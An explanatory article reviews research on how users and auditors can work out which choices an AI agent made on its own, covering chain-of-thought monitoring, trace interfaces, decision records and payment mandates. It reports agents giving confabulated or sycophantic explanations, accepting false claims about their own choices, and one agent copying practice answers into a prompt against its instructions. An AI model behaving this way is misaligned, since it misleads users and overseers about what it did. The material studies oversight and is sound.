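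*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) concerns influences that a user would want to know about. In one test, a model chose between two options after reading a message that included a background detail. A second model then read the chain of thought, quoted every passage related to the detail, and judged whether the detail had driven the choice. It had to answer no if it found no such passage.

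That rule shows why reading the reasoning isn't enough. Suppose the words "only one room left" led an agent to book a hotel quickly, but its chain of thought discussed only price and distance. A judge following the rule would have to conclude that the words had no influence. Nisbett and Wilson would have made the same mistake if they had relied on what shoppers told them. They knew position mattered because people favoured one end of the table even though the stockings were identical.

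Researchers can study an agent in a similar way, by repeating a request with and without the words "only one room left" and counting how often the booking changes. This would be better evidence of influence than the agent's explanation, but it would show what tends to affect the agent's choices, not necessarily what decided a particular booking.

A model asked afterwards to explain its choice may also give reasons for a choice it didn't make. Wu had 15 models choose between two answers and give reasons, then told them they had preferred the other answer and asked them to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In an earlier trial, DeepSeek-V3 first criticised an answer as vague and repetitive. When told it had preferred that answer, it praised it as focused and clear.

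The models could still see their original choice in the conversation, so they only had to reread it to correct the mistake. When Wu had them state the choice without reasons, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false version. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting it 1.5% of the time to 51.7%. Six models still almost always corrected it. Most of the 15 are well behind today's best systems, and newer ones may do better.

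Models were much more likely to give way when Wu correctly stated their choice but said the other answer was better and asked them to reconsider. The median switching rate among 13 models was 91%. An agent should sometimes change its mind when asked, and doing so is different from misremembering a choice. But this tendency to give way makes leading questions risky, because a user who asks "You took the cheap rate because I told you to save money, didn't you?" may get agreement even if that isn't what happened.

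Nisbett and Wilson's test also applies to agents' explanations. If another model could produce the same explanation from the request and the receipt alone, the agent's explanation is no evidence that it has special access to its own reasons. Wu cites work by Lindsey that tested such access more directly. Researchers inserted concepts into models' internal processing, and even the best models detected them only about 20% of the time. This suggests that models have some ability to report on their internal states, but far too little for a user to rely on.

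An agent's explanation can still be useful because it may point to a web page, a preset or a line in the instructions that the user can check. "I chose the cheapest rate because of a rule in the product settings" is much more useful than "I chose it because it offered the best value", because the user can check the settings for that rule.

### When the user's account comes from the agent

A user who left the agent to work alone may know nothing about the refund terms except what they read in its report. When the colleague asks, the user repeats the agent's explanation, "We took the non-refundable rate because the dates were fixed." This repetition adds no evidence, though the colleague, hearing the same explanation from the user and the agent, may reasonably think that one confirms the other.

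People may be less ready to adopt an AI's account if they form their own judgement before reading it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, those who had first made their own judgement were less likely to repeat it than those who saw the recommendation first, both in the teaching plan they chose and in the reasons they gave for it. Those who saw the wrong recommendation first also did worse than people who had no AI, but this comparison is less secure because the procedures differed.

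The trainees were making decisions, whereas a user reading a report is trying to explain a past one, but a similar precaution would take little effort. Before opening the report, the user could write down what they asked for, which options they remember seeing and what they remember approving. If they write "hotel near the venue, under $200, don't remember any refund terms" and then read in the report that they wanted the non-refundable rate, they have a reason to check.

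## Working out what happened from a trace

The user can also check the agent's report against the trace, which is what the interface shows of the agent's steps. With a trace, they don't have to rely on memory, but they still have to find the right step and understand it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied the trace of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft browser agent whose users can edit its plan and take over its browser. The trace consists of the plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots taken at regular intervals. Clicking an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot. The screenshot shows what was on the page, while the text is written by the model and can be wrong in the same ways as an agent's report.

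Suppose the hotel agent took 40 actions. Its trace might include the line "Selected standard double, $168" between opening the room page and entering the guest's name. The screenshot before that line might show both rates, and the user would learn that a refundable one existed.

### Why choices are hard to find

Working out what happened from a trace is hard partly because traces are long. In the first of three studies of Magentic-UI, nine of the 12 participants found its text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. One said that if they didn't check a step immediately, it was hard to go back.

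Chronological order also makes choices hard to find, because the parts of a choice may be far apart. The user's price limit is at the start of the hotel trace, the two rates are in the middle, and the consequence may only become clear a month later. Suh and colleagues note that a direction the agent abandoned may leave nothing in the finished work, so a reader has to search the intermediate entries for it. They tested their interface, Atlas, on research runs that averaged 84 minutes. An average run contained about 170 papers, hypotheses and other items, including about 22 options the agent had put off and six it had ruled out.

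### What people missed with the full trace

Participants in the first Magentic-UI study, all employees of a large technology firm, ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, to save a recipe site's tuna appetisers to a file in alphabetical order, and to work out how much a family would save on four aquarium visits by buying annual passes. They could watch the agent, step in, or read the trace afterwards.

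The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for side dishes. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

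Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else. This is a reasonable way to score results, but it can count a run as correct when the user would have chosen differently, and it would have counted the non-refundable room as correct.

Some participants had doubts but didn't follow them up. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, which they thought defeated the purpose, then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

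### Three ways to shorten a trace

The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. Each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation summary was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the evidence.
- The Specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Below these it listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family wanted a museum membership without guest passes.

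Twelve people took part, eight of them from the first study. They judged whether the agent's answers to questions were correct, with three tasks for each summary. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three. Participants could also say there wasn't enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when it was right | Average time per task |
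|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The Specification did best but took longest. Participants also opened the full trace more often with it, eight times compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation summary. The comparison is rough because participants used each summary on different tasks. The 39% and 65% come from only 23 judgements each, so one unusually hard task could account for much of the difference.

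The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong. If the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the Specification showed a tick. This is realistic, since software that summarises a trace may also repeat its mistakes. Repeating them limits how many errors any such summary could reveal.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Six of the 12 participants explained accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

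But a sensible process supports an answer only to the extent that the process would have looked different if the answer were wrong. An outline of the aquarium task might read "find the ticket prices, find the pass prices, multiply by four visits, subtract". The outline would be the same whether the agent found the child's price or invented it, because "find the ticket prices" doesn't show where each price came from.

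An outline can reveal that the agent skipped a step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a place's reviewers had children, a check the task required. People who compare the agent's steps with what they would have done can catch such an omission, but they are less likely to catch a step the agent did badly.

The amount of evidence on display also persuaded four participants. One accepted a wrong answer because they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. Others thought they had checked thoroughly but had missed some screenshots.

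A sensible outline of an agent's steps doesn't show who made each choice. "Search for hotels near the venue, compare rooms, book" is a sensible outline no matter who chose the refund terms. A user who reads it and thinks "that's how I would have done it" has learned that the agent's method was acceptable, but not which choices the agent made on its own.

### Stating requirements and assumptions

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept Magentic-UI's trace and added a Specification linked to it. The Specification marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found enough information, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots.

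Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the results in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use a web browser freely. They answered yes or no to "Is this result correct?" and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary:

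g = J × (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) / s

Here *s* is the standard deviation for the two conditions combined, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate the gap. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they averaged 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives about −0.67, which *J* shrinks to −0.65. The minus sign means participants were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

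| Outcome | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all tasks | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, all tasks | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

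The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48, and it seems to come from rejecting fewer correct answers rather than from catching more errors. The reported percentages and average ratings fit only if participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace but none with the other.

Participants who missed an error were more than a point more confident with the new interface. The interval for this difference is the only one in the table that excludes zero, and only barely. It also appears to have been calculated as if the 22 missed errors were independent, but some must have come from the same people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The direction of the difference is still worrying, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer have less reason to check it again.

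Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. One participant went through the plan, requirements and assumptions, and accepted a result because each made sense. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss mistakes elsewhere. Many used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new interface's effect on accuracy. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life.

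### Where an assumption came from

The list of assumptions is the part of these displays that comes closest to showing users what the agent chose for them. One participant in the third study said they would have had to read much of the ordinary trace to find the agent's assumptions, whereas the new interface clearly showed that the agent had picked the most common dog breed when others were possible. Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them for a task of their own.

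However, a trace can show an assumption without showing where it came from. The aquarium's website has a box for residents to tick, and Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user was not a Washington resident. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user was a resident. It had no information about the user in either case, so the layout of each website probably determined the assumption.

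Someone who read only the aquarium trace might conclude that the agent had judged the family to be visitors. They would suspect the unticked box only if they compared the trace with other runs. Similarly, the hotel user would learn from "assumed that the user did not need free cancellation" that they hadn't made this choice, but not whether a "best value" label had influenced it.

### Finding out what the agent did

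The people Peng and Li interviewed wanted to know what an agent had changed on their computer, which is a different problem from checking an answer. Twelve of the 16 could not clearly explain what a skill, an add-on for the agent, could do. One realised during the interview that they had expected the agent to keep checking with them. Another wanted a summary of what remained after the task, because they couldn't work out what needed cleaning up from a log of past events.

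Peng and Li designed AgentTrace to answer such questions. Its five views correspond to five dimensions of a run:

- the task timeline, with the agent's steps in order
- resource touchpoints, such as the files, websites and passwords it used
- permission history, with the tool, account and approval behind each step
- action provenance, which links a step to what triggered it, such as the user's request or a web page
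- persistent side effects, meaning changes that remain after the task ends

Twelve other people tested a mock-up of AgentTrace on three prepared scenarios. In the first, an agent got a Python project running but also edited the computer's settings. In the second, it installed a third-party skill. In the third, it finished its task but left a background process running. Participants reviewed each scenario both with AgentTrace and with a chat-style summary and simplified log.

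Participants answered 84.7% of factual questions correctly with AgentTrace and 61.3% with the summary and log. With AgentTrace, they also identified more of the risky actions (3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.1) and scored higher on questions about what they would inspect or undo (3.4 out of 4, compared with 1.6). Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.6 to 5.9 out of 7.

These gains are large for such a small study, but the better layout may not explain all of them. The simplified log may have left out information that AgentTrace included. Participants also saw every scenario twice, so they could use what they had learned the first time. The researchers varied the order, which partly offsets this, but comparing only people's first view of each scenario would be cleaner. Participants also gave higher ratings for "calibrated trust", but self-ratings can't establish this because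 it depends on whether people's trust matches how the agent behaved.

Some participants found the provenance view, which was the most relevant to who chose an action, less intuitive than the other views. They had difficulty when the distinction between the user's intention, a skill's setup instructions and the agent's own planning was subtle, and these are the cases in which a user would need help with attribution. Peng and Li don't report a separate accuracy score for questions about what triggered a step.

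Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared layouts more fairly in *AgentGUI*, since both interfaces provided the same kinds of information. They tested AgentGUI, a program for watching and directing agents, against the standard dashboard of an agent called Hermes. Eight participants each read two runs, one per interface. In one run, an agent trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other, it tried to improve a prompt for answering medical questions.

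Participants answered 14 or 15 factual questions per run, such as how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had entered. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. A single score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

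The quiz gave the location of the relevant information, so it tested how well participants could look something up, not whether they would have thought to ask. Even some factual questions were hard to score. The researchers dropped one that had no correct answer and accepted a second answer to two others.

In one run, the agent made a choice that would have suited a question about attribution. It copied answers to the practice questions into its final prompt, which its instructions prohibited. A reader could tell from the trace that the agent did this, and from the instructions that the user hadn't asked for it. In another run of the same task, the agent noticed it was doing the same thing and rewrote the prompt.

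### Finding the options the agent passed over

Atlas makes it easier to see what an agent decided against. It shows the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Selecting a ruled-out branch displays the reason recorded for closing it.

To evaluate Atlas, Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers for two research goals each and had an agent work on them. Each participant spent 20 minutes reviewing each run, one in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel beside a document viewer. The median rating for how clearly they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why.

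The chat panel in the standard workspace listed the same abandoned directions, but participants often failed to find them, so they could have had access to every choice without knowing about most of them. With Atlas, one participant noticed that the agent had tested only two of the four or five hypotheses it proposed, and the participant planned to test two of the others. Eight participants treated the abandoned branches as ideas they might return to.

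Participants felt better informed, but these results do not show that they understood the decisions correctly. Confidence can rise without people catching more errors, as it did in the third Magentic-UI study. The recorded reasons also come from the agent's account of its own work, so a branch marked "ruled out because the question was underspecified" may be easier to find than the same words in a log without being more accurate.

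Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, found that people could follow every step and still not learn why the agent had picked an option. Eight people used an Excel add-in that paused after each step, described it in plain language and highlighted the cells it affected. One complained that the agent hadn't explained why it chose one of several options. Three wanted to ask follow-up questions.

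The researchers then built Pista, which adds a reason for each step, shows the formula behind it, and lets the user ask questions or change only that step. They compared it with an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Sixteen people used both agents on financial spreadsheets, then explained aloud what each had done and why.

Participants completed about as many parts of the task with Pista as with the other agent (53% and 50%), but their explanations were more detailed with Pista, averaging 4.38 points compared with 2.94. The researchers gave a point for each mention of, for example, a step, a formula or the reason for a change. This measures how much people said but not whether it was true, and a participant could score well by repeating Pista's explanation.

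Participants also recognised their own thinking in Pista's steps. One said it had set out all the steps they had wanted to take, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. This feeling was partly justified, since they could correct the agent as it worked. But a user who agreed with a step may later believe they thought of it themselves. Another participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to be thorough, which would make it easier to miss a choice they disagreed with.

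### What the studies asked

The new displays look more or less successful depending on what the researchers measured.

| Study | What participants had to work out | Main result with the new display | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Whether the answer was right | 77% correct, compared with 73%; more confident when wrong | Correct answers and confidence |
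| Peng and Li | What the agent did, what was risky and what to undo | 84.7% of factual questions correct, compared with 61.3% | Correct answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Facts about the run | 90 seconds per question, compared with 145; 93% correct, compared with 80% | Speed and correct answers |
| Suh and colleagues | What the agent decided and why, and what to do next | Clarity of decisions rated 6.0, compared with 3.8 | Felt understanding |
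| Sabouri and colleagues | What the agent did and why | More detailed explanations; similar task success | Detail and felt understanding |

People answered more questions correctly when the answers were somewhere in the trace, as in the tests of AgentTrace and AgentGUI. Judging whether a result was right was harder, because participants had to notice what was missing or badly done. Better organisation helps more directly with finding answers in the trace than with judging results.

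To work out who made a choice, a reader has to look up facts, such as the user's request and the agent's click, and also notice what the request left open. Atlas came closest to testing this, since participants considered what the agent had decided and why, but a high rating for the clarity of decisions doesn't show that someone could tell the agent's choices from their own. The Magentic-UI studies were about whether results were right, and the tests of AgentTrace and AgentGUI were mainly about what had happened. Participants in the spreadsheet study explained the agent's actions, but the researchers didn't score whether they credited the right party with each choice.

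### Working backwards from one choice

Reading a whole trace is slow and an outline can mislead, so a user with a specific question may do better to start from the result. The hotel user could find the first step where the $168 rate appears, open the screenshot before it, and compare the options there with the original request.

Suppose the screenshot shows the refundable room at $189. The user's limit was $200, so their instruction allowed both rates and didn't settle the refund terms. If the trace contains no later message from the user about refunds, the user can rule out their own instructions as the source of the choice without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning.

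The remaining possibilities are harder to separate. The screenshot may show a "best value" label beside the cheaper rate, but not whether the label influenced the agent. The trace won't include a developer's preset if the product keeps those instructions hidden. A comment such as "choosing the cheapest suitable room" could result from the label, the preset or the agent's own judgement. The distinction may not matter to a user who only wants to show that they never asked for a non-refundable room.

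## Records that mark who chose what

The trace showed that the hotel user hadn't chosen the refund terms, but it didn't show whether those terms resulted from the "best value" label, a preset or the agent's own judgement. The product could have saved some of this missing information while the agent was working.

### What an ordinary log leaves out

An action log of the booking might contain three lines:

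- 14:03:10, selected rate, $168, user's account
- 14:03:35, clicked "approve", user's account
- 14:03:42, paid by card, user's account

The log shows clearly what was done, but it identifies who did it only by account name. An agent working in the user's browser uses the user's account, so the log would look the same if the user had picked the rate by hand.

Giving the agent its own account would show that the agent selected the rate, but not whether it was following an instruction. More information is lost when several programs share the work. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which runs a third-party skill, which calls an outside service. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an investigator can see which program made it but not who started the task or how the skill became involved.

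Logs can also omit blocked attempts and approvals. In another of their examples, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but not that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person approved the rewritten one. Without those steps, a reader can't tell whether the email was ordinary or an attempt to get round the check.

A single missing field can make it impossible to tell whether an agent obeyed a rule. Suppose a company requires its agent to get approval before paying for anything non-refundable. An auditor needs to know whether each purchase was refundable, whether somebody approved it, and when. If the log never records refundability, the auditor can't check the rule, however many payments the log lists. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record.

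### A record for the non-refundable rate

A decision record has a field for each thing the user may later need to know. Suppose the hotel product has a preset that tells the agent to take the cheapest suitable rate. The record for the refund terms could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Non-refundable rate, $168 | Software |
| Alternatives | Same room with free cancellation, $189 | Software, from the page the agent read |
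| Supporting instruction | "Under $200"; nothing about refunds | Software can copy the words, but somebody has to judge what they cover |
| Source | Not the user's instruction; the preset "take the cheapest suitable rate" was active | Software in some cases, otherwise an inference |
| Approval | One click from the user's account, for the whole booking | Software |
| On screen | Copy of the confirmation screen, with "non-refundable" in small type | Software |
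| Stated reason | "Cheapest rate within budget" | Agent |
| Author of the reason | Agent, before payment | Software |
| Time | Selected 14:03:10, approved 14:03:35, paid 14:03:42 | Software |

The source is the hardest field to fill in. If the preset is code that removes every rate except the cheapest, the software can record with certainty that the preset determined the refund terms. If the preset is a sentence in the model's instructions, the software can record only that the model received it, because the model might have chosen the cheapest rate anyway. The field needs to allow "not established", because an agent that has to pick one source will record guesses as if they were certain.

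The list of alternatives should be selective too, since the user doesn't need a record of all eighty hotels the site may offer. The useful ones fit the request and differ in a way the user might care about. An agent that overlooks refunds could leave out the $189 rate, so it would be safer for the software to save the rates on the room page as well.

The click on "approve" also covered the hotel and the payment, so three decision records would refer to that click and to the same copy of the screen.

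It also matters when the agent wrote its reason. A reason written before payment can't be a response to the user's complaint a month later, but it may still not be the agent's real reason.

Programmers could use a simpler version. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent adding a feature may also decide how long to keep users' data or whether a new screen works with a screen reader. They recommend that the description accompanying an agent's code list every choice the task didn't specify, and that teams record which agent and settings produced the change and who approved it. These recommendations come from a review of philosophical papers about AI agents, and nobody has tested them with software teams. Listing the unspecified choices still seems worth trying because users are least likely to know about them.

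### Following a result back to the prompt

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's provenance model to cover AI agents. The extended model links each tool call to the agent that made it, the data it used and produced, and any AI model call that informed it. It also links each AI model call to the prompt, the response and the model's settings. Someone can follow these links backwards from a result, or forwards from an error to everything it affected.

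Souza and colleagues designed the system for a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that prints metal parts in layers. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several options, another program scores them, and an agent uses GPT-4o to pick one. The choice feeds into the next layer, so one mistake can spread through the part. A researcher could ask which options the agent had at layer 2, what GPT-4o's response was, and how the decision influenced later layers.

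The sensors didn't yet have a live connection to the simulation, so Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on an imitation of the workflow. Their evaluation, which they call preliminary, shows that the links make it possible to answer such questions, but it didn't measure how often people would interpret the answers correctly.

The hotel user could follow the links from the payment to the model call that selected the rate, and from there to the prompt. If the prompt contained the preset and the "best value" label, the user would know that the model had received both, even if the ordinary trace didn't show the preset. They still wouldn't know which of the two had affected the choice.

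PROV-AGENT also links people and organisations to a whole campaign, a group of related runs. This is enough to show whose experiment it was. To show who chose the refund terms, a booking product would also need to link the user's messages and clicks to individual choices.

### A record the user can edit

Aporia, the programming assistant described in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, starts recording decisions before the agent writes any code. It asks the programmer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' names from authors, and saves the answers in a list called the Decision Bank. The programmer can change or withdraw these answers and add decisions Aporia didn't ask about. Aporia also writes tests to check whether the finished code follows each decision.

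In the study, 14 programmers each added two features to a conference website, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code. Both tools used the same AI model. Afterwards, participants described the rules their code followed, without looking at it. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described after using Aporia contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. They described about 11 rules each time, so this is roughly half a mistake per person with Aporia and one and a quarter with Claude Code.

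The Decision Bank may be only part of the reason participants knew more about their programs with Aporia. They also made about three times as many decisions when using Aporia, and may have learned more simply because they had to think about the program. The study compared complete tools, so it can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of having a list to consult.

Participants also listed up to three decisions and rated who had made each one, from "entirely myself" to "entirely the assistant". The accuracy test compared participants' descriptions with the code, but did not check these ratings against a record of who had decided. The 4.7% figure therefore concerns what people knew about the result and doesn't show whether they could correctly say who made each decision.

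A yes in the Decision Bank can also mean different things. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The participant approved those decisions, but Aporia had proposed them. A record that listed only the answers would make the decisions look like the participant's ideas, so it should also include who wrote each question.

Editing can also make the list misleading as evidence. Suppose the hotel user answers "no" when the agent asks whether they need free cancellation, then changes the answer to "yes" after booking. Someone reading only the current list would think the agent had ignored them. Participants in the Aporia study suggested a history of how their goals had changed, and a decision record needs one so that a reader can see which answer applied when the agent acted.

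### Who had the idea and who decided

The most detailed records of this kind come from *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026). One scientist worked with a team of Claude Code agents to study films of tiny crystals at a US X-ray facility. A lead agent passed work to others that operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The three experiments took more than 50 active hours, and the researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents.

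AI models then read the messages and listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in each one. They linked each decision to any earlier idea it adopted. A repeated idea counted only where it first appeared, so an agent couldn't get credit for passing on the scientist's suggestion. An instruction that introduced a new action counted as both an idea and a decision.

The scientist's share of the work depended heavily on what the researchers counted:

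| Measure | Scientist | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Text written, measured in tokens (pieces of words) | Under 1% | 74–86% |
| Ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% |
| Decisions made | 31–38% | 53–58% |
| Decisions on ideas somebody else proposed | 51–55% | 35–44% |

The ranges cover the three experiments, and the other agents account for the rest. The scientist made about a third of the decisions, and just over half of those in which one party ruled on another's idea, despite writing very little of the message text. But 52–62% of the scientist's decisions used another participant's idea or evidence, so a record of who chose an action would often have to name both the scientist and an agent.

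These figures depend on the accuracy of labels that models added afterwards. To test how consistently people apply such labels, Luthra and colleagues had two people use written definitions to label 60 messages by main purpose. The two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, and most of their disagreements were between similar purposes, such as proposing an idea and making a decision. However, the researchers had deliberately included hard cases, and they used the labels only to choose which messages to examine more closely.

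The researchers also checked whole chains, such as one linking an idea, the decision that adopted it and the person or agent responsible for each. Two models from a different company confirmed 79–94% of the chains, and a human checker confirmed 62–86%. Checkers most often rejected the link between a decision and the idea behind it. When the researchers counted only chains that both outside models confirmed, the share of all decisions that drew on somebody else's input fell from 42–52% to 37–46%.

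The overall pattern therefore holds even if a fair number of the labels are wrong, but a user with one disputed booking needs the right answer about that one choice. The link they need most is also the least reliable. The study involved a single scientist at one facility, so the shares may be quite different elsewhere.

A correct record of a decision may still not explain what happened. In one episode, the agents' settings allowed measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements still followed a 0.05-millimetre grid, and another agent then corrected the code. Before that correction, a decision record would have correctly listed 0.01 millimetres as the chosen minimum, even though the instrument was still measuring on the 0.05-millimetre grid.

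### Inferring the source from the log

Most agents don't keep decision records, so researchers have also tried to infer the source of a choice from ordinary logs. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that the source depends on which part of the action is being asked about. When an agent cancels a flight, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation may explain why it cancelled, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message.

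Their method gives the log, the action and a question to a small AI model, which can be different from the model that acted. It first writes an alternative action without the detail in question. For "Where did this reservation number come from?", the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that number. The small model then compares the real action with the alternative, and the method calculates how much each word in the log affects its preference:

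wᵢ = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ / τ)

Here aᵢ is how sensitive the model's preference is to a small change in word *i*, and Rᵢ is how similar the word is to the question. The setting τ controls the balance, with a small τ giving more influence to similarity. (The method works with tokens, but words are easier to follow.) The score for a whole log entry is:

score = (sum of wᵢ for the words in the entry) / √(number of words)

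Dividing by the square root of the word count keeps an entry from scoring highest just because it is long. A four-word entry with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 scores 6/2 = 3. A 16-word entry with a weight of 0.5 for every word has a higher total, 8, but scores only 8/4 = 2.

The full system uses three small models. If they all rank the same entry first, the system accepts that entry as the source. If they disagree, another model chooses from the entries that any of the three ranked in its top three.

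Liu and colleagues tested this on A3Bench, their collection of 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs. The questions ask which policy an action followed, where a detail came from, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour. The system found the right source for 64.5% of the 1,041 questions they hadn't used to tune it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tried, scored 60.4% when given the log and the question directly. Stronger models have appeared since, so the small models may no longer have an advantage.

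The system was wrong about more than a third of the sources. It recovered the exact set of intermediate steps connecting the source to the action in only about 30% of cases. It could save an investigator time by suggesting where to look first, but it isn't accurate enough to settle a dispute.

A more basic problem is that the system always selects a log entry. Every question in A3Bench has exactly one source in the log, but if the agent chose the non-refundable rate on its own judgement, no entry would be the source. The system might then select the user's "under $200", which would wrongly attribute the agent's choice to the user. Researchers could test for this by adding questions whose correct answer is "nothing in the log".

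Liu and colleagues also say that their method traces evidence in the visible history, not what caused the action inside the acting model. The small models were not involved in producing the agent's action, so what affects their preferences may not have affected the agent.

### Signed purchases and recorders in cars

Payment companies need records that parties who don't trust each other can accept. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, documents digitally signed so that later tampering can be detected. A Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Each has an open and a closed form. An open Checkout Mandate contains the user's goals and constraints before the agent has settled on a purchase. The closed one contains the user's or the agent's authorisation of a specific purchase.

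According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, an open Payment Mandate can include a budget, permitted payees and a date range. The merchant and the payment processor return receipts, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. PayPal, which uses earlier names for the mandates, says banks and card networks can see whether the person was present or had approved the conditions in advance.

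If the hotel user had signed an open mandate for a room under $200 and the agent had then authorised the $168 rate, the two documents would show that the user set the limit and the agent made the purchase. An ordinary card payment wouldn't show this. If the user had signed a mandate for the final purchase themselves, it would be good evidence that they approved it.

A signed mandate, like a click on "approve", doesn't show that the user noticed the refund terms or knew about the $189 rate. PayPal therefore overstates what mandates prove when it says they give consumers "non-repudiable proof of intent".

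UN Regulation 157, an older precedent, requires cars with automated lane-keeping systems to carry a recorder. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, when the driver overrides it, and when it asks the driver to take over. After a crash, investigators can use these entries to work out whether the car or the driver was in control.

This works because control of the car passes between the two at identifiable moments. An agent product could record similar moments, such as when the user took over the browser or handed it back. But the user's control over a booking doesn't end when the agent starts work. Their price limit still applies while the agent chooses the rate, so a record of who was in control at 14:03 wouldn't show who chose the refund terms.

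### Legal duties and the user's access

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help people identify risks, monitor systems after they go on sale and oversee their operation. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

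An agent that books hotels probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since that category mainly covers uses such as recruitment, credit decisions and safety parts in products. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 is about what the system can record. It doesn't require a field for who chose something or give an ordinary user the right to read the log, so a company could comply fully and still give a customer only a receipt.

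OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, so that they can check its work without approving every step. This would solve the problem of access, but a list of actions would have the same gaps as any other action log, so the ledger would also need to include the choices the user's request left open.

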